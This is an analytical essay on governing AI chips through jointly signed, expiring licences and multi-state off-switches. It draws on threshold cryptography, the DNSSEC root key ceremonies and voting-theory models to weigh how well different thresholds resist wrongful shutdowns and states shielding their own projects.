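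Accidental shutdowns would be rare while every state wants the chips on. If each of forty states failed to answer one request in ten, independently of the others, about one renewal in 2,600 would fall short of the threshold. With two renewals a day, that is roughly one failure every three and a half years, and a second attempt would usually succeed. The risk grows quickly once some states refuse on purpose. If eight refuse, four absences among the other 32 are enough to block a licence. At the same failure rate, this would happen in about 40 percent of renewals before any second attempt, so eight states would have a good chance of causing a shutdown that is supposed to require twelve. A government could also improve its chances by attacking other members' signing centres, which might be easier than winning their votes.

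FROST makes this somewhat worse, because an attempt fails if one of the chosen signers stops halfway or sends a bad piece. The coordinator then has to start again without that signer. Connolly and colleagues mention an additional protocol that handles such failures. The coordinator can't forge a signature, but if it did nothing, every chip would shut down once the current licences ran out. The holders can do without a coordinator by exchanging all their messages directly.

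Officials could not approve the licences one at a time. In Petrie's embedded design, a million chips with ten thousand blocks each and two renewals a day would need about 230,000 signatures a second, with 29 states contributing to every one. Even the firmware version, with one licence per chip per week, would need more than one a second. Machines would have to do the signing. If each state's machine signs automatically until officials tell it to stop, a government that can't decide still helps keep the chips on. Without an order to stop, a state counts towards a shutdown only if its machine fails or loses its connection.

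A treaty could go further and let one central office issue the licences, and require it to stop when it receives an order signed by twelve members. An owner would find it harder to block an order from reaching that office than from reaching a chip in the owner's own building. But the members would have to trust the office to obey, and the 2026 proposal would have states hold the switch directly because a central organisation might be captured.

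Earlier proposals for shared control were mostly about starting a training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "start switch" that would let several parties vote digitally on large runs and veto them, and calls the idea speculative. It warns that every party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress. It adds that voters need to know something about a run to judge it, but the developer may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Belfield likewise compares multiparty control to handing out vetoes. A start switch alone would not stop a run that turned out to be dangerous after everyone had approved it, whereas a licence that expires gives the voters another chance to stop it.

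No one has built a prototype of either kind. Ansari rates multiparty control of training runs as "speculative" and lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open question. The mathematics of threshold signatures is much more developed than the engineering and politics of using them on chips.

### Who signs the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of signing rules. It mainly covers rules that a flexHEG device enforces on every owner, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A device would accept new rules only with the right signatures. Each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, and a device without a new set would then lock or fall back to a restricted mode. Anyone who can block the next update could therefore threaten a shutdown, even if the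 parties never meant to build an off-switch.

In the basic configuration, a few major states or groups of states act as "approvers", and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one approver's seat. Unanimity makes it hard for any faction to write rules for its own benefit. But it also means a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about the risk agrees, and adding approvers tends to worsen this problem and slow negotiations.

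The main alternative is to require *k* of *n* votes to approve an update. Aarne and Petrie expect large states to resist this unless they hold enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could combine against them. A majority might slow the type of chip that one country relies on, or threaten new rules to make a leading country share its technology. (They put the number of votes needed to block at *n* − *k*, but that is one too few, since the remaining *k* votes could still pass the update.) A state might still accept the arrangement if it thinks it is as likely to need protection from a dominant rival as to be dominant itself.

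### Holding the chips hostage

Requiring unanimity is a cautious way to change the rules, but it is reckless for renewing them, because any one approver can threaten to withhold its signature and let all the chips lock unless it gets what it wants. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign, so that its rivals' chips stop while its own keep working.

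Aarne and Petrie propose making renewal easier than change. All approvers must sign new rules, but a smaller fraction, such as a majority, can extend the current ones. If negotiations fail, the old rules continue and the chips keep running. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With three approvers and a majority requirement, two can still refuse together to renew the rules and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this, since a group could use the threat to insist on more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

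The 2026 proposal has the same problem at a larger scale. It requires signatures from 29 of 40 states, so no single state can normally block a licence. But once eleven states refuse to sign, each licence needs all of the other 29, and any one of them could demand concessions for its signature, even if it has no view on the danger.

Making renewal very easy creates a different opening. Suppose a single approver can extend the old rules. All the approvers discover a new risk and sign stricter rules, and then one of them secretly signs an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there have no way of knowing that stricter rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences:

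- More approvers could have to sign an extension, which makes the secret harder to keep but increases the risk of hostage-taking.
- Chips could report which rules they are running, although a government might claim that the missing ones were lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting extensions. They leave the details of this to further research.

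A high voting threshold itself gives some protection against contradictory documents. If 29 of 40 states must sign every document, any two documents must share at least 18 signers (29 + 29 − 40 = 18). At least 18 states would therefore have to sign both the public rules and a secret extension that contradicted them. With a threshold of 12, two groups could sign contradictory documents without any state signing both.

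### What a chip may always do

FlexHEG's baseline ruleset would leave most ordinary work unaffected by a shutdown, which makes a shutdown less useful as a threat. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

The exemptions for small clusters and approved models both need care. To qualify as small, a cluster would need proof that its outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger one. A model's approval would be permanent, even if someone later discovered a dangerous use for it. If any state could approve programs by itself, it could exempt its own project from the common rules.

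With a good baseline, most chips that serve existing models to the public might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply. Aarne and Petrie think this could make a separate procedure for extensions unnecessary. It could even make the veto attractive, because if everyday services were safe from disruption, states might want new AI development to proceed only while every major power consents. The baseline would also make voting by *k* of *n* easier to accept, because a state that disliked the new rules could let the old ones lapse and rely on the baseline. They doubt that a major power would tolerate this indefinitely, since it would be shut out of frontier research. They also expect the baseline to be too difficult for early hardware.

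Another way to protect owners from future updates is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. But a ratchet would prevent states from adding restrictions when new evidence of danger appeared, and a device sold without a licence requirement could never be given one.

### A licence from any one major state

After discussing general rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the opposite of a minority trigger for licensing particular chips. A licence from any one of a set of major states would keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. If there were five such states, four that agreed a project was dangerous could not use the switch to stop it while the fifth kept signing licences.

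They propose this as a protection against abuse, and it is a strong one. No government could use the switch against a rival among the five, because the rival would sign its own licences. For the same reason, the switch would be useless against a dangerous project run by any of the five, or by a smaller country that one of them backed. It would still work against smugglers, terrorists and companies that no major state would support. Aarne and Petrie discuss such licences largely as a way to deal with misuse and missing chips, and the rule makes sense for those purposes.

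For a body of forty members, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What stops the chips | Effect of one member's silence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed "off" command | 12 signatures | Helps to keep them on | The owner can block the message |
| Licence signed by 29 members | 12 refusals or failures to sign | Helps to switch them off | Outages and hostage-taking |
| Central office that must obey 12 members | 12 signatures | Helps to keep them on | The office can ignore the order |
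| Licence from any one of five major members | Refusal by all five | None while another of the five signs | One willing state can protect a project |

Aarne and Petrie's prediction that large states will insist on a veto also applies to licences, but the veto would have to take a different form. The power to refuse is enough to block new rules, but a country that wants to keep its own chips running needs the power to grant a licence by itself, and refusing other countries' licences would not help it. The states with the most AI chips would probably ask for this power to grant licences alone, which the 2026 proposal is designed to deny them.

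### The key to the internet's address book

The internet's Domain Name System has relied on a key under shared control since 2010. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and a security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that nobody can forge the answers. The chain of signatures leads up to a single root key. A subsidiary of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key as part of a set of functions known as IANA.

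The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two US sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a separate seven for each site, from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden and Tanzania. None of the officers may have ties to ICANN, its subsidiary or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must cooperate to recover it. Losing three shares would make recovery impossible, so the holders must prove every year that they still have theirs.

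The officers' smartcards unlock the device, which holds the whole root key. This is a weaker form of sharing than a threshold signature, in which no complete key exists anywhere, and it depends more on the hardware and on people watching. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from keeping them in a safe, in deposit boxes that the officers can open only with their own keys. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the officers explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. The signing is a formal ceremony witnessed by members of the internet community, because outsiders would have less reason to trust a signature made in private.

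These ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the sixty-first in April 2026. At each one, the root key signs the operational keys that Verisign will use for three months of daily work. A treaty body could divide the work in the same way to avoid making 230,000 joint signatures a second. The states would jointly sign an operational key each day, and a server would use it to issue the licences. A vote to stop would take effect only after the current operational key had expired, and the chips would need a reliable way to check the date.

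The root system is also a slow dead man's switch. No signature made with the root key may be valid for longer than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would run out within about six months, and computers that check them would begin to reject the answers. The organisers made this unlikely by requiring only three of the seven officers at a site, so five would have to be missing to prevent a ceremony there. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says that the staff try to have at least four at every ceremony. A thirty percent trigger among seven people would require five signatures, so three absences would stop the system.

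ICANN recalls that the pandemic forced the ceremonies to go ahead with remote attendance only. On 7 April 2020 the root key operator revised its policy to allow extra signatures in a disaster. At a ceremony sixteen days later it signed nine months of operational keys instead of three, and it did the same in February 2021. It had to hold the signatures for the later months until they came within the 180-day limit, and the exception needed the consent of both operators and their senior managers. This was a sensible way to keep the internet running. The equivalent for AI chips would be to stockpile nine months of licences in case the voters could not meet, which would disable the off-switch for as long as the stockpile lasted.

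The holders of these cards and shares are technical experts who want the system to keep running, and none of them represents a government worried about a rival's data centre. Their record is good evidence that a group spread over many countries can keep a shared key safe and usable for sixteen years, but much weaker evidence of how the holders would behave if some of them stood to gain by refusing.

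The root key's operators can replace it, an advantage that chips with a wired-in public key would lack. They generated the current key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Many computers automatically accept a new key after they have seen it, signed by the old one, for thirty days. By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the systems that report their status had accepted the current key.

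## Whether a low threshold prevents shielding

Under a thirty percent threshold, 29 out of forty states can still shield a dangerous project, so the 2026 proposal's claim that no coalition could do so is false if taken literally. The claim can only be about coalitions that are likely to form.

Suppose the drafters of a treaty could estimate two numbers. *S* is the size of the largest bloc that would shield a dangerous project, and *A* is the size of the largest bloc that would order an abusive shutdown. If *S* of the *n* members refuse to act, *n* − *S* remain, so the threshold *m* can't be higher than that. To prevent abuse, *m* must be higher than *A*. A threshold does both jobs only if

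*A* < *m* ≤ *n* − *S*

With 40 members, 25 shielders and 8 abusers, any threshold from 9 to 15 works, and thirty percent, or 12 votes, is in the middle of that range. Other coalitions give different answers. The last four columns of the table give the danger that remains under each rule:

| Coalitions among 40 members | Thresholds that work | Unanimity (40) | Two-thirds (27) | Majority (21) | Thirty percent (12) |
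|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state shields, one would abuse | 2 to 39 | Shielding | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 25 shield, 8 would abuse | 9 to 15 | Shielding | Shielding | Shielding | Neither |
| 5 shield, 24 would abuse | 25 to 35 | Shielding | Neither | Abuse | Abuse |
| Three rival blocs of 14, 13 and 13 | 15 to 26 | Shielding | Shielding | Neither | Abuse |
| Two rival blocs of 20 | None | Shielding | Shielding | Shielding | Abuse |

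Drafters should choose a simple majority if they expect the blocs that would shield a project to be about the same size as those that would abuse the switch. A simple majority prevents both shielding and abuse by blocs of up to 19 states, whereas a thirty percent threshold would let 12 states abuse the switch. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on shielding blocs being much larger than abusing ones. That is plausible, because a state can help shield a project by doing nothing but must act deliberately to help order an abusive shutdown.

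No threshold works when *A* + *S* = *n*, which happens when the world splits into two blocs. With 20 states on each side, the threshold would have to be above 20 and no higher than 20. An uneven split has the same problem. If 25 states face 15 and the smaller bloc has a dangerous project, the threshold must be 25 or less for the others to stop it, but the same 25 could then stop a harmless one. This is a problem for an off-switch because the United States and China lead in AI, and many of the other members may side with one or the other.

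Under a thirty percent rule, blocs of 25 and 15 could each switch off the other's chips, which some people would want. Aarne and Petrie consider letting every bloc disable much of the others' compute through operating licences, and compare the result to a less explosive version of MAIM's deterrence by sabotage. They don't expect blocs to use this power regularly. It would be meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A leading state would probably call the same threat an abusive trigger, so the drafters can't estimate *A* until they agree on what counts as abuse.

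### Who has a vote

In a coalition of three, where one state meets the thirty percent threshold, the condition holds only if *A* is zero, meaning that no member would abuse the switch. If the coalition included all 193 members of the United Nations, an abusive shutdown would need 58 votes, four more than the 54 African members could cast together, and shielding a project would take 136 refusals. But most of the states that would join as the coalition grew from ten members to 193 have few AI chips. They may care little about the outcome and be willing to trade their votes for something else.

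The states with the most chips might insist on votes in proportion to compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 percent. With votes in those proportions and a threshold of 30 percent, the United States could shut down any country's project alone. It could also protect all of its own projects, because the other countries together would have only 25 percent of the votes.

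These shares are from early 2025, and the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true figures could be quite different. However, the conclusion is not very sensitive to them. The other countries could trigger the switch together only if the American share were 70 percent or less, and the United States would lose the power to trigger it alone only if its share fell below 30 percent.

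Votes could instead be weighted by population. Under the 2026 proposal, the allocation of compute would reflect population and need, although the proposal's summary does not extend this to votes. India and China each have between 17 and 18 percent of the world's people, so together they could trigger the switch, while the United States, with about 4 percent, would need many partners. How votes are weighted therefore matters at least as much as whether the threshold is thirty percent or some other number.

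Unequal votes are common in existing institutions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes a body in which the European Union has 45 percent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 percent. If thirty percent of the votes there could trigger an off-switch, the EU would be the only member able to do so by itself. The body requires unanimity on many issues, which limits what the EU can do with its votes but also lets any member block a decision.

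Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main voting systems and conclude that all of them are unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. This lets members who care more have more influence. They think it could solve the problem in theory but may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. A further drawback for an off-switch is that the government whose chips were at stake would care more than almost anyone and would probably be rich, so it could buy many votes against a shutdown.

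### Why states may decline to act

Even with a threshold of only twelve votes, each of the twelve governments would be acting against a state that could punish it. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) gives examples from the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops. Egypt at first supported an American complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). When Egypt withdrew its support, the United States pulled out of talks on a free trade agreement with it. The United States also threatened to cut off aid to African countries that kept their restrictions on imports of modified crops. A government about to lose its most advanced AI project would have a much stronger motive to retaliate than the United States had in these disputes over corn.

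A state may also leave the risk to others. Schneider and Slantchev model a group of countries voting on an action that only some of them want, such as a peacekeeping mission. In one arrangement, only the countries that vote in favour pay for it, so a supporter can vote against it and hope that enough others vote in favour. This temptation grows with the expected number of supporters, because each vote is then less likely to be decisive. The remedy in the model is to *raise* the number of votes needed, so that each supporter's vote matters more. This is a problem for the 2026 proposal's claim that a low threshold would make intervention easier.

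A low threshold does help against ordinary hesitation. Suppose 30 of the 40 members privately believe that a project is dangerous, and each independently has an even chance of voting for a shutdown. The vote would then reach a threshold of 12 about 90 percent of the time, but a simple majority of 21 only about 2 percent of the time.

But this advantage depends on how willing the states are to vote for a shutdown. If each has only a three in ten chance of doing so, the chance of reaching twelve votes falls to 16 percent. Even if each has a five in ten chance, a given state's vote decides the result only about 6 percent of the time. A government that expects serious retaliation would have good reason to withhold its vote and hope that twelve others vote for the shutdown. To avoid this, a group of exactly twelve states could agree beforehand to vote together or not at all. Each would then know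 that the shutdown fails without its vote.

Schneider and Slantchev also consider requiring every country to contribute to an approved action, however it voted, which removes the reason to hide support. For an off-switch, all members could promise to compensate any state that suffered retaliation for its vote. But members might not keep that promise, and in the model, sharing the burden this way works only if countries care enough about future cooperation.

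A government could also protect its project by offering other states something in return for refusing to trigger the off-switch. In *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, Eldar (2008) finds solid evidence of vote-trading in the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, the WTO and the International Whaling Commission. The buyer may offer money, a vote on another issue, or the continuation of aid that it threatens to withdraw. Rich countries can also help a seller get loans from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. Small countries have a strong incentive to sell because they have equal votes on many matters that they care little about.

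The cost of bribing states to block a shutdown depends on how many more states support it than the threshold requires. If 15 states are ready to order a shutdown and the threshold is 12, the project's owner must persuade four of them to abstain. If 25 are ready and the threshold is 21, it must persuade five. A lower threshold therefore makes bribery more expensive only if it leaves a larger surplus of willing states. It also makes an abusive shutdown easier, because a state needs 11 partners when the threshold is 12 and 20 when it is 21.

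Eldar thinks vote-trading can sometimes help. When members are supposed to judge what is best for everyone, as in a vote on a dangerous project, a buyer can win support for a good decision from states that would otherwise have opposed it for selfish reasons. A country that feared an AI project could offer hesitant members security guarantees or cheap access to approved models in return for their votes. Whether trading would help or hurt the off-switch then depends on which side has more to offer, and in the hardest cases the project's owner would be one of the world's richest states.

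Secret voting would make both retaliation and bribery harder, because anyone threatening or paying a state could not check how it had voted. Threshold signatures already conceal who signed, except from a coordinator that collects the pieces of the signature. But secrecy would also hide which states were behind an abusive shutdown. Eldar notes that selling votes damages a country's reputation only when others find out.

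Shielding also depends on what happens when a government does nothing. If machines sign licences until officials intervene, the project continues. If officials had to approve each day's licences by hand, a frightened government could help to stop the project by doing nothing, and could blame a technical fault. Manual approval would therefore do more than a lower threshold to overcome reluctance, but it would also cause many more accidental shutdowns.

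### Whether the losing side would accept the result

Even when enough states vote for a shutdown, the outvoted side may refuse to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rules can survive when nobody can force a government to obey. In their model, *N* governments repeatedly decide whether to act together. If all of them take part, each receives a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a government either *L*, which is less than *B*, or *H*, which is more than *B*, and only that government knows its cost. A government favours the action if its cost is *L* and opposes it otherwise.

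If some outside power could enforce the result, the best rule would approve an action whenever the supporters' total gain was at least as large as the opponents' total loss. The number of votes needed is then

*N* × (*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*), rounded up.

In an example with two governments, Maggi and Morelli set the benefit at 1 and the costs at 0.5 and 1.2, so a supporter gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.2. With the same values and forty governments, the formula gives 12 votes, which is the proposal's thirty percent. Twelve supporters would gain 6 in total, while 28 opponents would lose 5.6. A submajority rule can therefore be efficient when each supporter gains much more than each opponent loses. An off-switch might meet this condition if a shutdown prevented a catastrophe and caused the other members only some delay, but not if the opponents lost more than the supporters gained.

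Maggi and Morelli exclude submajority rules from the rest of their analysis because such rules can lead to endless reversals, with half the members voting for a change and the other half voting to undo it. An off-switch with licences that need 29 signatures would have the opposite problem, because 12 states could keep the chips off for as long as they liked, even if all the other 28 wanted them back on.

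Without an enforcer, an opponent obeys only if the loss of future cooperation would cost it more than it gains now by refusing:

*H* − *B* ≤ *U* × δ / (1 − δ)

Here *U* is the average value of cooperation to a government in each round, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the government values the next round relative to the present one. Suppose *U* is 0.05. A government that would gain 0.2 by refusing obeys if δ is at least 0.8. If it would gain 2, δ must be at least about 0.98, so the government must value the next round almost as much as the present one. Governments that expect to lose power soon, or that hope a lead in AI will end their need for cooperation, are unlikely to be that patient.

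When governments are too impatient to keep to the efficient rule, the best alternative is unanimity, under which no government has to act against its own interests. A threshold between the two doesn't help, because an outvoted government gains just as much by refusing to comply whether 21 members voted against it or 39. Maggi and Morelli conclude that an organisation may do best with majority voting on technical matters and unanimity on sensitive ones, which is roughly how the European Union works. Stopping another country's most advanced AI project is an extremely sensitive decision, and unanimity would let that country protect the project with its own vote.

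Chips that respond directly to the vote are meant to solve this problem by providing the missing enforcement. They also resemble an arrangement in Schneider and Slantchev's model in which members hand resources to a neutral agent that acts only if a vote passes the threshold. This works even when members care little about the future, because nobody has to threaten them into carrying out the decision. It costs more to run, but judging by the model, countries might pay a great deal for it when nothing else works. If chips could do this reliably, a low threshold would be much more realistic than the history of voting in international organisations implies.

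Governments would then be tempted to disobey at an earlier stage. A government that can't defy a shutdown after the vote can still refuse to join, decline to install the off-switch, or prepare a supply of chips without it. Maggi and Morelli find that payments to the losing side make majority rule easier to sustain, but only up to a point, because the countries that owe the money may not pay and supporters may pretend to be opponents to collect it. An AI treaty could compensate a state for its idle chips, but probably not by enough to satisfy one that expected to dominate the others.

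Maggi and Morelli's main results assume that countries start out alike and don't know which side of future disputes they will be on. Neither assumption holds for AI, because a few countries own most of the chips and can guess whose projects the others would want to stop. Maggi and Morelli expect that if some members have less to lose from the organisation's collapse, the best workable rule may give those members a veto. This matches Aarne and Petrie's prediction that major powers will demand a veto, which would restore shielding for the states most likely to run a dangerous project.

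In the model, an organisation does best under some conditions to begin with unanimity and change to majority rule as it grows and membership becomes more valuable, and it never does best to change from majority rule to unanimity. An AI agreement could similarly start with consensus between the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, and adopt a lower threshold later, but both countries would have to agree to give up their vetoes.

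### Shielding outside the vote

A state can also protect a project by keeping it secret from the other members. It could use chips that lack the off-switch or, as Aarne and Petrie point out, divert controlled chips to a hidden data centre and tamper with them there. The number of votes needed for a shutdown makes no difference if nobody proposes one, or if the order doesn't affect the project's chips.

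Inspections can close some of these gaps. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a government slipped compromised chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be less than 10 percent for 100 chips, 63 percent for 1,000, and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. The test covers only chips from inspected factories, so it would not detect a secret factory.

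A government that falsely reported chips as lost would also give reluctant states a respectable excuse for not acting. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". An off-switch is well suited to it because the treaty could automatically deny licences to any chip reported missing. An honest government would lose nothing, since it would no longer have the chips. No state would have to accuse another of lying.

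Whether a state would try to cheat depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two blocs to examine this. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. A race also carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the first bloc to cheat wins the race with probability *p*, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, which is less than the value of cooperating if *p* is below 0.74. They think quick detection would keep *p* well below that, because the other bloc would start racing too.

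The result is sensitive to how much states value winning. If winning is worth 2, cheating is worthwhile for a state with only a 56 percent chance of victory. The risk of catastrophe would have to be about one in three to raise the required chance back to roughly 75 percent. These values are illustrative, but they show that an agreement that is stable between cautious governments could fail if one of them came to believe AI would give it lasting dominance.

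A low trigger threshold could raise or lower *p*. If the hidden chips still need licences, just twelve of the other members can cut them off before the cheat has built much of a lead. If the cheat has freed its own chips from the off-switch, it needs only eleven allies to shut down its rivals' chips.

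## Wrongful shutdowns under a low threshold and how to limit them

If twelve of forty states can trigger a shutdown, they can stop a harmless project as easily as a dangerous one. They might do so by mistake, or deliberately, to hold back a rival or extract a payment. Better evidence reduces mistakes but does little to deter states acting in bad faith. Limiting that abuse depends more on how long a shutdown lasts, who can end it, and what consequences the states that ordered it face.

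### Honest mistakes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong when any one member of a group can act for everybody. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Every country means well, but each one's estimate contains some random error, and the country with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly wrong.

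AI development is similar, because one developer that underestimates the danger may be enough to cause a disaster. An off-switch is meant to prevent that. But if any one state could trigger it, the state most pessimistic about a project would decide whether that project continued. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of "spoiling" as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

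If each of *N* states has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmless project to be dangerous, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of 40 states independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly voting to shut down a harmless project, the chance that at least one will do so is 98.5 percent. A switch that any one state could trigger would stop nearly every harmless project. Requiring twelve votes reduces the chance of a wrongful shutdown to about 0.04 percent.

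That figure depends on the states deciding independently. Suppose instead that they vote as four blocs of ten, each with a 10 percent chance of error. Two mistaken blocs would then be enough to shut down a harmless project, and the chance of that is 5.2 percent, more than a hundred times higher. If all forty states relied on the same intelligence report, and the report had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 10 percent under any threshold. The vote count is meant to measure independent judgements, but allies who share intelligence may supply only one or two of these between them.

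Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their data and reasoning, though they expect some disagreement to remain even after thorough discussion. They also suggest that each member allow for the curse when it interprets its own evidence. In their model, a single agent should act whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. Each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often talk as if the curse affected every group, overlooking that agents who allow for it suffer much less.

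Another of their remedies is a majority vote, which does nearly as well in their five-agent example as full knowledge of the truth. It works because the member in the middle decides, so extreme estimates on either side have no effect. Under a 12-vote rule, the twelfth most worried of the forty states decides. This is far better than letting the most worried state decide, but it still leans towards shutdown.

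Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress began with people who defied the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, makes this concession its main point. A state that is alone in its alarm about an AI project could also be right, but a treaty can guarantee it a hearing without giving it the power to shut anything down.

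### How many votes amount to good evidence

A high threshold prevents wrongful shutdowns but stops fewer dangerous projects. The best number of votes depends on how well states recognise danger and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Economists have studied this trade-off for decades. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) examines how people who share a goal but differ in ability should combine their opinions. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the result to people whose accuracy depends on which answer is true. Such differences in accuracy are common. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) mentions genetic tests for cancer that are better at detecting the disease than at ruling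 it out.

States judging a secretive AI project might have the opposite weakness, and rarely raise false alarms but often miss real danger. Suppose that each state recognises a dangerous project 40 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless one 10 percent of the time. A vote for shutdown is then four times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is harmless (0.4 / 0.1). A refusal is only two-thirds as likely (0.6 / 0.9). If the states judge independently, the evidence in a vote with *v* in favour and *n* − *v* against is the product of all these ratios:

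4^*v* × (2/3)^(*n* − *v*)

This is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two explanations fit the result. With nine votes out of forty, the ratio is about 0.9, so the result is slightly more likely if the project is harmless. With ten votes, the result is about 5.5 times as likely if the project is dangerous. Ten is therefore the best threshold if the harm from stopping a harmless project, multiplied by the chance that the project is harmless, equals the harm from allowing a dangerous one, multiplied by the chance that it is dangerous.

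Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, give the general formula. Let *h* be the chance that a state recognises real danger and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm. Let *R* be the expected cost of a wrongful shutdown divided by the expected cost of a missed danger. The best threshold is then

[*n* × ln((1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)) + ln *R*] / [ln((1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*)) + ln(*h* / *f*)], rounded up.

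They assume that every member is right more than half the time, both when the danger is real and when it isn't, and these states don't meet that condition. But *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) assumes only the weaker condition that an alarm is at least as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

Suppose next that only one in every hundred projects the members consider is dangerous, and that the two mistakes are equally harmful. *R* is then 99, and the best threshold rises from ten votes to twelve, which is exactly thirty percent. So the 2026 proposal's threshold is reasonable for states with this pattern of accuracy.

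It is a poor choice for states that are better at recognising danger but also raise more false alarms. If each state is right 70 percent of the time in both situations, about twelve of the forty will raise a false alarm over a typical harmless project. A 12-vote rule would then stop harmless projects more than half the time:

| Votes needed | Harmless projects stopped (40% recognition, 10% false alarms) | Dangerous projects missed (same states) | Harmless projects stopped (70% recognition, 30% false alarms) | Dangerous projects missed (same states) |
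|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | Almost none | Almost all | Almost none |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 80% | Almost none |
| 12 | 0.04% | 7% | 56% | Almost none |
| 21 | Almost none | 93% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With 70 percent accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of twelve votes only if the expected harm from a missed danger is at least 772,000 times that from a wrongful shutdown. Someone who expects a dangerous project to cause human extinction might accept that ratio. Most governments probably would not, and they would do better with a simple majority.

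The case for a minority trigger rests partly on the claim that intelligence services are much more likely to miss a dangerous project than to imagine one. There is some evidence for this. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, the paper that sets out the 2026 proposal, notes that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme of about 40,000 people after signing a treaty against such weapons. Western intelligence learned only from defectors that the programme was about ten times larger than estimated. The paper expects secret AI work to be even harder to detect, because automated projects will need fewer people and leave fewer traces. But states that know how little they can see may become more suspicious, which would raise the rate of false alarms too.

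The relative harm of wrongful and missed shutdowns matters less in a large body. Laslier and Weibull show that as the number of voters grows, the best threshold, as a percentage of members, comes to depend only on the voters' accuracy, because their combined votes provide so much evidence. If states raise false alarms 10 percent of the time and recognise danger 57 percent of the time, the best threshold is about 30 percent, which means 12 votes in a body of 40 and 58 in a body of 193.

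### States with unequal information

A few countries have far better intelligence than the rest. If all members want the same outcome, the best rule gives the better-informed ones more votes, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show how to calculate the weights. A state that recognised danger 90 percent of the time and raised false alarms 5 percent of the time should have nearly three times the weight of one with rates of 40 and 10 percent. But the states with the best intelligence are probably also the ones with the largest AI projects and the most to gain from stopping a competitor's. Giving them extra votes might reduce honest mistakes but increase abuse.

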